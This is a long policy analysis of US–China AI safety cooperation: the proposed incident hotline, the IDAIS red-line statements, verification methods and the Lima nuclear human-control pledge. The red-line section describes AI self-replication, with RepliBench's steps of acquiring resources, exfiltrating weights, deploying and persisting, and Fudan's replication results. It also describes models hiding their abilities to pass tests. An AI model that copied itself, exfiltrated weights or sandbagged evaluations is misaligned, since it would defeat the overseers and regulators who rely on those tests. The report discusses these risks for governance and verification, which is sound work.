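On 20 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua CISS, told The Straits Times that it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. He thought it would need named contact points, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. He also thought the two governments could agree on these without trusting each other, because both are vulnerable.

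Within a week the proposal had become an agreement in principle. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, presents the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents". Both governments agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel", but this wording doesn't describe the channel.

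The line doesn't seem to have opened since. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides "had agreed to establish". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the line was working, who would staff it or which incidents would lead to a call.

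Part of the difficulty is that the governments may not know about an incident themselves. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its big AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

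The United States lacks the first of these. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay for Project Syndicate, note that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has wide powers over its companies, but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body devoted to AI safety. The official on the phone in either country might therefore have little to report.

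The line could also fail for the same political reasons as earlier ones. China's Commerce Ministry placed the AI dialogue under the economic and trade talks led by Bessent and He, and listed the agreement on the incident line among the results of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives AI the attention of two powerful officials, but it also ties AI to a dispute over tariffs and chips. The current truce in that dispute runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, so it could plausibly suspend AI talks over chips. Triolo thinks a line could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

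### What an official line would leave for unofficial contacts

A working official line would make unofficial contacts less valuable as insurance. Suppose half of the official failures in the example come from confusion about whom to call and half from a political refusal to talk. Suppose also that unofficial contacts are usable in 38% of the first kind and 2% of the second, which averages to the original 20%. A line with named staff on each end would prevent the failures that come from confusion. Official channels would then fail in 25% of crises instead of 50%, and the remaining failures would all be refusals, in which unofficial contacts are usable only 2% of the time. The expected benefit of unofficial contacts would drop from $250 million a year to $12.5 million.

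This would be good news, because the official channel would now handle the cases where a professor's introduction used to be the best hope. It would also weaken the claim that governments need unofficial dialogues as a backup, since a backup that can help only when leaders refuse to talk will rarely be useful.

The dialogues could, however, make the official line more likely to work. If an official call has the same 5% chance of averting the loss, each additional percentage point of reliability would be worth $25 million a year, twice the contacts' remaining value as a backup. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts whether the two countries would use the line effectively and sees the private sector's absence as a gap. Unofficial meetings can include company engineers without committing anyone to a policy. Participants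 could review incidents like the one at Hugging Face and discuss when each side would have wanted a call, what information it would have needed and who would have had it.

Scholars can begin some of this work on their own because it is conceptual. Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She also thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Experts from the two countries could test these distinctions against real cases. A Chinese participant may know, for example, that a report filed as a "research accident" would go to an office with no authority to alert senior officials urgently.

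Better definitions can prevent confusion and perhaps reduce the fear that a notification is a trick, but they would not make a Chinese leader answer a call he had decided to ignore for political reasons. They would also help only if the governments wanted that help.

Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told NPR in September that the committee planned to build its next Track II meeting around whatever the two presidents said about AI. Participants could usefully draft a list of incidents that should lead to a call, since neither government appears to have published such a list.

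## Proposals for red lines and verification that came out of the dialogues

A list of reportable incidents would be a small addition to the proposals the dialogues have already produced. The most ambitious texts are the five joint statements from the IDAIS meetings. Their signatories have proposed prohibitions for AI systems, emergency plans and ways for governments to check on each other.

### The five IDAIS statements

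The first statement came out of the Ditchley Park meeting in October 2023 and appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories wanted governments to register models above some level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted "clear red lines", though they did not name any, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

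Five months later they named five. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without a person's approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
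- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross these lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose head signed the statement. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to adopting the proposals.

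The Venice meeting in September 2024 was supposed to work out how to enforce the list, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has the most detail on institutions. National authorities would register models, report incidents and agree on contingency plans, and an international body would coordinate them. Developers would test models against "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that suggest a red line may be near. Above a threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. States would eventually check each other's claims through audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories gave no figures for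 any threshold and set no deadlines.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive people. Its signatories again asked for red lines and for safety assurance from developers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* acknowledged that much of the content echoed earlier statements, although Concordia's chief executive had signed the Shanghai statement. The wording of the red lines did change in an important way. The Beijing list mostly prohibits abilities, whereas the "Global Verifiable Red Lines" in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* apply to actions that AI must never take. Companies would find a rule about actions easier to accept, because a model that is good at managing computers will usually be able to copy files. Such a rule would also be harder to enforce before harm occurs, since a regulator would have to predict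 what the model will do as well as find out what it can do.

By its April 2026 meeting in London, the group was mainly concerned about criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signing, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected people with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They recommended identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, early access for people who defend computer networks, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They proposed that governments and developers set thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, under a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone.

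The London text is the most specific about what a government should do at home. It proposes that each leading country build its own capacity to test models. It has no list of red lines and no method for one state to check another. Domestic testing is easier to agree on than checks between states, and a government that fears terrorists has a reason to do it whatever its rival does. But a terrorist can download a model released in either country, so each government would still want to know how well the other tests.

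### What one red line would require

A regulator enforcing the Beijing rule on self-copying would first have to decide what it covers. The rule requires "explicit human approval and assistance". A cloud company's software routinely starts more copies of a model when more customers use it. An engineer approved that arrangement months ago but does nothing when a new copy starts, so a literal reading of the rule could prohibit an ordinary business practice.

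The rule also covers an AI system that creates a different system of "similar or greater abilities". A regulator would need to say which abilities count and how close they must be to count as similar. A glossary like the one by Brookings and Tsinghua would not be enough, because both governments would need the same definition.

They would then need a test for self-copying. Developers were already running such tests before the Beijing meeting. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described an outside group's attempt to find out whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. RepliBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides the task into four parts: getting resources such as money and computing power, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running.

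A test's result can depend on which parts it covers. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the four parts half the time, independently of the others. It would pass a test of copying alone 50% of the time, and a test of the whole sequence about 6% of the time. But if it could try the whole sequence 50 times, it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A government therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the task.

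Researchers disagree about whether models have crossed the red line on self-replication. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed it. The models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, but they started with access to their own files, so they did not have to steal them. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication and other dangers. According to a companion report, none of the 18 models tested against them had crossed a red line.

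These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers used different tests and defined the red line differently. Such differences would be a problem for a treaty, because one government could accuse the other of a violation while the accused government pointed to a respectable test that its model had passed. Pan and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory both signed the Shanghai statement, so the dialogue included people who could have compared the two definitions.

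Besides a test score, inspectors would need to know whether the developer had submitted the same model it planned to release, what tools the model had during the test, and whether it performed as well as it could. A model that can hide its abilities, which the fifth red line concerns, could pass a test for self-copying, the subject of the first. If inspectors did find a violation, the Ditchley remedy of shutting down every copy would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The London signatories recognised that such releases are irreversible. A strict rule on them would heavily affect Chinese companies, several of which release their leading models this way.

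### How one country could check another

The signatories of the Venice statement hoped that states would one day verify declarations of "significant training runs". An inspector would start by counting chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run at that threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. Few organisations can hide that many chips and the electricity they use.

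Fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. If 10,000 chips are missing from the register, their owner can complete the run in about nine and a half months. Inspectors would therefore need records from chip factories, and would have to track resales and visit data centres. Faster chips and better training methods would also make a fixed threshold out of date.

After counting the chips, an inspector would also want to know what they had been used for. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. An inspector could later repeat part of the training between two snapshots and check whether the result matched the record.

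Suppose the developer's record divides a run into 10,000 pieces and an inspector repeats 100 of them at random, which takes 1% of the original computing. If the developer falsified 300 pieces, the inspector has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer falsified only 10, the chance is about 10%. The method is good at catching large deceptions, but it works only on chips the inspector knows about, and it requires access to the training data and the weights, which companies guard closely. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong wants scientists to develop independent checks that would not expose weights or trade secrets.

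Shared evaluations would be less intrusive. Laboratories in both countries could run an agreed set of tests on their own models and exchange the results, or a neutral institute could run the tests. A digital fingerprint of the weights would let an inspector confirm later that the released model was the one tested. But developers who know the questions in advance can train a model to pass, and keeping the questions secret means the other country has to trust whoever wrote them. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons are particularly awkward to share, because a good set of questions could itself be useful to someone trying to make them.

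The three methods also differ in what a government would have to give up. A complete register of chips in China would show Washington any that had arrived in breach of American export controls. Beijing is unlikely to provide one while Washington is still trying to limit China's supply of chips. Exchanging test results would be much easier, but wouldn't reveal a model that the other government had kept secret.

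### Where the ideas came from

None of these proposals seems to have originated in the dialogues. Registration already existed in China, where rules from 2021 require some online services to file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Biden signed his order the day before CHAI released the Ditchley statement. Shavit published his scheme seven months before the Ditchley meeting and 18 months before the one in Venice.

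Even the demand for a way to shut down AI systems had an official Chinese precedent. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, includes the remark in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A Chinese scientist who signed the Ditchley statement three months later therefore stayed close to government policy on this point.

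The dialogues refined the ideas they borrowed. The Venice signatories acknowledged that their thresholds built on companies' voluntary policies and that safety cases were common in other branches of engineering, but they added mandatory audits and a role for governments. In Beijing, participants turned dangers that companies had been testing for into a short list of prohibitions that well-known scientists from China and the West would sign together. That was probably their most original contribution, though a joint signature matters less to a government if the signatories do not represent opinion in their own countries.

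It is harder to show that the statements influenced officials. Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, 27 governments and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul to identify thresholds at which AI risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The timing is consistent with influence, but China did not join the governments' statement, and companies had been publishing their own thresholds since 2023. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI is a better clue. Its head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March, and the company joined the Seoul summit's corporate safety pledges in May, though it may have had commercial reasons to join anyway.

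In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which included emergency response and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had asked for similar measures ten months earlier. But Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and named no body to carry it out.

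Similar wording is weak evidence, because the same people help write many of these documents. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a separate report on AI safety research. Campaigners use similar language too. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" limits. An official who uses the phrase could have picked it up from any of these sources.

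### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Organisers could make their proposals more useful by starting from what both governments already say. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for where the two countries agree. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then judged whether the overlap between the countries was strong, moderate or weak.

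The strong overlaps were on fairly bland points. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and about users knowing too little about the systems they used, and both favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of interested parties. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, safety tests, outside audits and registration. "Input controls", which include restrictions on computing power, were among the areas of weak overlap. This hurts the prospects for chip accounting, which would require the most trust on a subject where the documents had little in common.

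Even moderate overlap could hide large differences. In American documents, the concern about chemical weapons was how much an AI system would help someone build one. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss explosives would do well on the Chinese kind of test, but might fail the American kind if a determined user could get around the refusal.

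The results usefully summarize public positions in early 2024, but they are now badly out of date. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, and the researchers relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Two researchers independently judged each overlap but did not publish a statistical measure of how often they agreed. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and so has an interest in finding subjects for dialogue. Siddiqui and colleagues do warn, however, that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where there is common ground.

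One of their recommendations was that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. This has since become one of the most popular subjects in the unofficial talks. Brookings scholars and the London signatories took it up in 2026, and in July the chair of the World AI Conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. In September, Xiao Qian, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, suggested specific steps in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), including naming categories of critical infrastructure to protect and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

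These proposals are modest, and governments could act on them sooner than on limits to training. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes it harder for terrorists to obtain a pathogen even if the other country's screening is poor. A negative list for cyber activities is more difficult because both governments conduct cyber operations themselves and might disagree about whether a hacker was working for the state.

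### Whether more proposals would help

Xiao argues that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to allow scientists to meet. If she is right, a sixth statement from the same scientists would add little.

Her recommendation on sanctions would suit Beijing, since Washington imposes most of the technology restrictions in dispute. But she also criticises her own government for not setting out a public agenda for the talks. The IDAIS record partly supports her. The scientists have asked for independent audits since 2023 and for an international body since 2024, and unclear wording does not seem to be why either request failed.

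The objection goes too far when applied to verification. The political and technical problems are connected, because a government that can't check compliance with a limit has good reason to refuse it. A reliable method that protected companies' secrets would make agreement less risky for both sides. Dong is hopeful about such methods but thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics, since someone still has to decide where the red lines go and who supplies the test data.

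The usual reply to Xiao's argument is that politics can change quickly, and officials then use whatever is ready. The creation of China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is a fairly good example. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. After Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, well-connected Chinese experts designed a body that could take part in international discussions and was acceptable at home. It appeared in February 2025, and an official from China's main economic planning agency later publicly confirmed that the government supported it. However, an official summit created the opportunity, and Carnegie credits international forums and publications in general, not the unofficial dialogues in particular.

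The incident line announced in September 2026 is a more recent test. Signatories of the Venice statement had asked for agreements on incident reporting two years earlier. On 3 September, Xiao recommended emergency contact points between the two governments, and Bessent announced the American proposal 17 days later. But officials were probably already preparing the proposal by 3 September, and governments have known about hotlines since the Cold War.

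Officials may still draw on the experts' proposals when they decide how the line will work. Some of the London measures, such as DNA screening or early access for network defenders, are ready for a government to adopt on its own. Limits on training are much less ready. If Trump and Xi agreed on such a limit, their staff could borrow the general approach from the Venice statement, but they would still have to choose the threshold, decide which chips to count and find inspectors both countries would let into their data centres.

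## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments have agreed on one limit for AI that experts in the dialogues had already discussed. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Supporters of unofficial dialogue cite this success more than any other. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told NPR, in the story KPBS carried, that only years of Track II talks had made the agreement possible.

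### What the presidents agreed

Biden and Xi did not sign a joint text. Each government published its own account, and the wording differs slightly. The American sentence on human control appears in a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention AI, while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) includes the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

The agreement has no legal force. The presidents did not define "human control", and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

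The missing definition matters. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide accepts the warning and orders a launch. The government could claim to have kept its word because a human made the decision, even though the president had no realistic way to check the warning.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers this indirect influence harder to deal with than automated launch. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are seeing, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a study from the Stockholm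 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states and experts disagree about human control of nuclear weapons.

The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes informing the decision, that commitment would arguably cover the warning system in the example, while the Lima agreement covers only the decision itself.

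### How the agreement came about

These are the main steps that are publicly known:

- October 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua CISS hold the first round of their dialogue.
- 2022: The Pentagon makes its pledge. The United States, Britain and France make a very similar one in a paper for the United Nations, which doesn't mention AI.
- June 2023: Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announces that Washington will seek a global accord against letting AI authorise nuclear use without a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.
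- November 2023: Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, but make no nuclear pledge.
- April 2024: Hass and Kahl write that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agree on human control of nuclear use.
- May 2024: A State Department official publicly urges China to match the American pledge, according to RSIS (2024). China rejects the American position at the official talks in Geneva. Experts from both countries meet in Thailand the same week.
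- November 2024: Xi accepts the principle in Lima.

The Chinese rejection became public in June, when Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology on Biden's National Security Council, described it at a conference that The Washington Times (2024) covered. China may have rejected similar language again that autumn. A reporter in Lima told Sullivan that Beijing had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul with similar wording on nuclear launches, and Sullivan did not dispute it.

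Shanahan was at the meeting in Thailand. DefenseScoop did not name the organiser, but the series had taken up AI by about 2018, so it was probably separate from the Brookings dialogue. Over the years the participants had worked on definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They also role-played accidents. In one, a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land", and Green-Land has to persuade its rival that an algorithm was to blame. A former senior US official thought the exercise was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants because it showed them that broad principles would not settle a real incident.

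The details were harder to agree on. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that weapons should be 75% safe and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former US official wasn't sure the Chinese official was joking.

In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish a set of standards for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate a fatal accident before it puts the weapon back into service. They briefed Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again afterwards, which gave the meeting a real connection to the American government. But the standards concerned weapons that malfunction, not who orders a nuclear launch, so they are weak evidence for Shanahan's claim.

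The Brookings sessions dealt with the nuclear question more directly. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (Brookings, 2025) records a public event in January 2025 at which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution described the scenarios she had designed for the dialogue. Some early ones already combined AI with nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

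### Who claims the credit

Kahl, who led the American team, said at the January event that the participants were proud the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts agreed on, but he did not say that the participants had caused the agreement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, seemed to trace the presidents' agreement to the joint glossary. That is hard to believe, because the glossary came out only three months before Lima and none of its first six terms was specifically about nuclear weapons.

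An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI probably would not have been among the results of the 2023 summit in California. Officials, the participant said, had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. If so, the dialogues helped start the official talks on AI, a smaller contribution than producing the nuclear agreement.

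The American officials who worked on the agreement don't credit Track II in their accounts of it. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would visibly separate China from its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan calls Track II discussions "valuable" but doesn't connect them with the agreement. In a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he credited high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart for setting up the official AI talks.

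Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, calls the agreement a sensible and important step in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but he also leaves out the dialogues. AI Safety in China instead attributes the agreement to the official Geneva talks, although the Chinese delegation had rejected the idea there.

The officials' silence doesn't refute Shanahan, since some of them may not have known where their Chinese counterparts got their advice. But Beran, who worked on the same National Security Council, did credit Track II with helping to restore military talks. Shanahan was the only source in the NPR story for the claim about nuclear weapons. When he wrote at length about the agreement a year earlier, he recommended Track II talks for the future but did not say they had contributed to the agreement.

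No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why Beijing changed its mind. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan about the change, he said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making, only that the two sides had not reached the agreement at Woodside and now had (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

### Three possible explanations

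The dialogues probably did not supply the idea. The United States had adopted a stronger version in 2022 and publicly proposed an international accord in 2023, and Chhabra called human control "long-stated" American policy. The idea could have passed from government to the dialogues, since Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it made the 2022 pledge and later led the Brookings team. Showing that the dialogues were the source would require a pre-2022 record of officials taking the idea from a Track II meeting.

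A better argument for the dialogues is that they made an American idea acceptable in Beijing. Sullivan said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A Chinese scholar who had spent years discussing the subject with Americans could tell those officials that this proposal was safe to accept. According to Xiao Qian, the Chinese team could draw on nearly 30 experts who also met among themselves, so the idea could spread well beyond the people at any one session.

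The teams had also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos undercut the argument that one side could skip safeguards because the other didn't understand the dangers. Such reassurance might have made Chinese officials less suspicious of the American proposal.

The dates count against this explanation but don't rule it out. The experts had agreed by April 2024, but the Chinese government still said no in May. Their advice may have needed more time to reach the right people, or it may have made no difference. The dialogue could also have helped in Washington. If Chinese specialists had no objection in principle, American officials had a reason to keep asking after Geneva.

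The wording is another small clue. Hass and Kahl had written about human control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons", which is closer to the Lima sentence than to the broader American pledge of 2022. But negotiators facing a reluctant partner would probably have dropped the more demanding part of that pledge anyway, and in June Chhabra was already speaking only of the decision to launch.

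The remaining explanation is that both leaders wanted an easy result and would have found this one without help. Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and the statement didn't require either side to dismantle anything. Sullivan called it "relatively low hanging fruit" in the PBS interview, although he had written a month earlier that there is no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government.

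But if the agreement was that easy, it is strange that the presidents didn't reach it in California a year earlier. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests one reason. Washington had already committed itself, so a joint pledge may have been less attractive to Beijing, which would have made a promise without getting a new one in return.

Beijing's thinking then changed, though expert advice may not have been the reason. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* argues that Russian talk of nuclear war had shaken China, which would explain why Xi was willing to depart from Moscow's position. Like every other public account of Xi's motives, this explanation is inferred from events.

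Chinese government papers from May to November 2024 would do most to settle the question. Shanahan would be largely right if officials cited the Tsinghua experts when they recommended accepting the sentence, and largely wrong if they were mainly concerned with Russia or with giving a departing president something in exchange for a quiet transition. Dated drafts of the sentence and the American team's notes from its briefings would also help. None of this material appears to be public. The available evidence is Hass and Kahl's article, the two governments' accounts of the meeting and the recollections of people with a stake in the answer.

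On this evidence, the dialogues may well have made the agreement easier to reach. But the claim that it was only possible because of them goes much too far, since American officials already had the idea, kept proposing it after at least one refusal, and negotiated the text themselves.

### What the agreement was worth

Neither side is known to have given anything up, and the United States had already accepted a stricter rule. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows exactly what China planned for AI in its nuclear forces, but Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal launch procedures.

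A government that secretly planned to automate its launches could therefore have made the same promise. Xi did suffer diplomatically by taking a different position from Russia, and a president who breaks a public pledge risks embarrassment. These consequences make the statement somewhat more credible than a promise with nothing at stake, but an American planner would be unwise to rely on it.

Sullivan defends the agreement as a start. He thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and that the statement showed they could. McGuire doubts that it shows much about other subjects. He thinks nuclear launch is probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026)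 is more hopeful and proposes that specialists from the two governments work out what human control means in practice, then move on to conventional weapons.

The two governments had done very little of this by late 2026. Sullivan said in Lima that the incoming Trump administration had not assured him it would carry the agreement forward. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and CNAS reports that no further talks followed. Also in October 2025, *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found that both countries were still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

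*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official dialogue on military AI to build on the Lima agreement. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS suggested that the United States and China bring in Britain, France and Russia and agree on detailed ways to assess risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to decide which uses are unacceptable.

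According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions on how each would put the principle of human control into practice. Any such talks would have to start almost from the beginning. The United States and China have not said publicly whether a false alarm from an AI system in a nuclear warning network would be a reason to use the incident line they announced in September 2026.

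## Use of the dialogues by state agendas and united front work

Sullivan found that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals to limit what AI can do as a trap. Many Americans are equally suspicious of the unofficial dialogues. They think Chinese experts attend because the Communist Party finds the meetings useful, for reasons that may have little to do with safety. The Party has long worked through outsiders, a practice it calls united front work.

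### What united front work is

United front work is the Party's effort to guide and mobilise people and groups outside it, in China and abroad. Mao Zedong described its purpose as mobilising the Party's friends to strike at its enemies, according to Mattis (2025) in *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China*, a statement to the US Senate. Mattis is president of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation.

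The United Front Work Department coordinates united front work and deals with religious groups, private business, intellectuals and exchanges with foreigners, among other areas. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, brings academics and businesspeople together with diplomats and intelligence officers. There they learn how to describe Beijing's policies to audiences at home and abroad. Wang Huning, the Party's fourth-ranking leader, chaired the conference when Mattis testified. Xi Jinping also set up a high-level group in 2015 to coordinate united front work across the bureaucracy.

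Much united front work is mundane. One local branch of the United Front Work Department spent nearly a million yuan in 2022 on sleds, safety nets and other snow-sports equipment for a village, according to ChinaFile's *Holding Sway* (2023).

United front work builds relationships with influential people, often openly and legally, so that they will support the Party or at least not oppose it. It differs from diplomacy, which openly represents a government, and from spying, which tries to obtain secrets, though the categories overlap. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes the Party using united front work to find ethnic Chinese chip specialists around the world and win them over.

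Mattis says united front work is part of the Party's everyday business and doesn't need special orders. If he is right, a professor at an AI dialogue could serve the Party's purposes without being told to. That would also make an accusation of serving the Party very hard to disprove, since showing that the professor had no instructions would not clear them.

### The Jamestown mapping

In 2026 Jamestown published a study by Cheryl Yu of organisations tied to the united front system in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany. Yu identified 2,294 of them from open sources, including Chinese government records, according to The Bureau's *Beijing's Hidden Army*. LatestLY's *CCP's Global Influence Machine Unmasked in Democratic States*, which relays reporting from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party, says they include hometown societies, alumni circles, trade bodies and student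 groups, and that ordinary members may not notice anything political.

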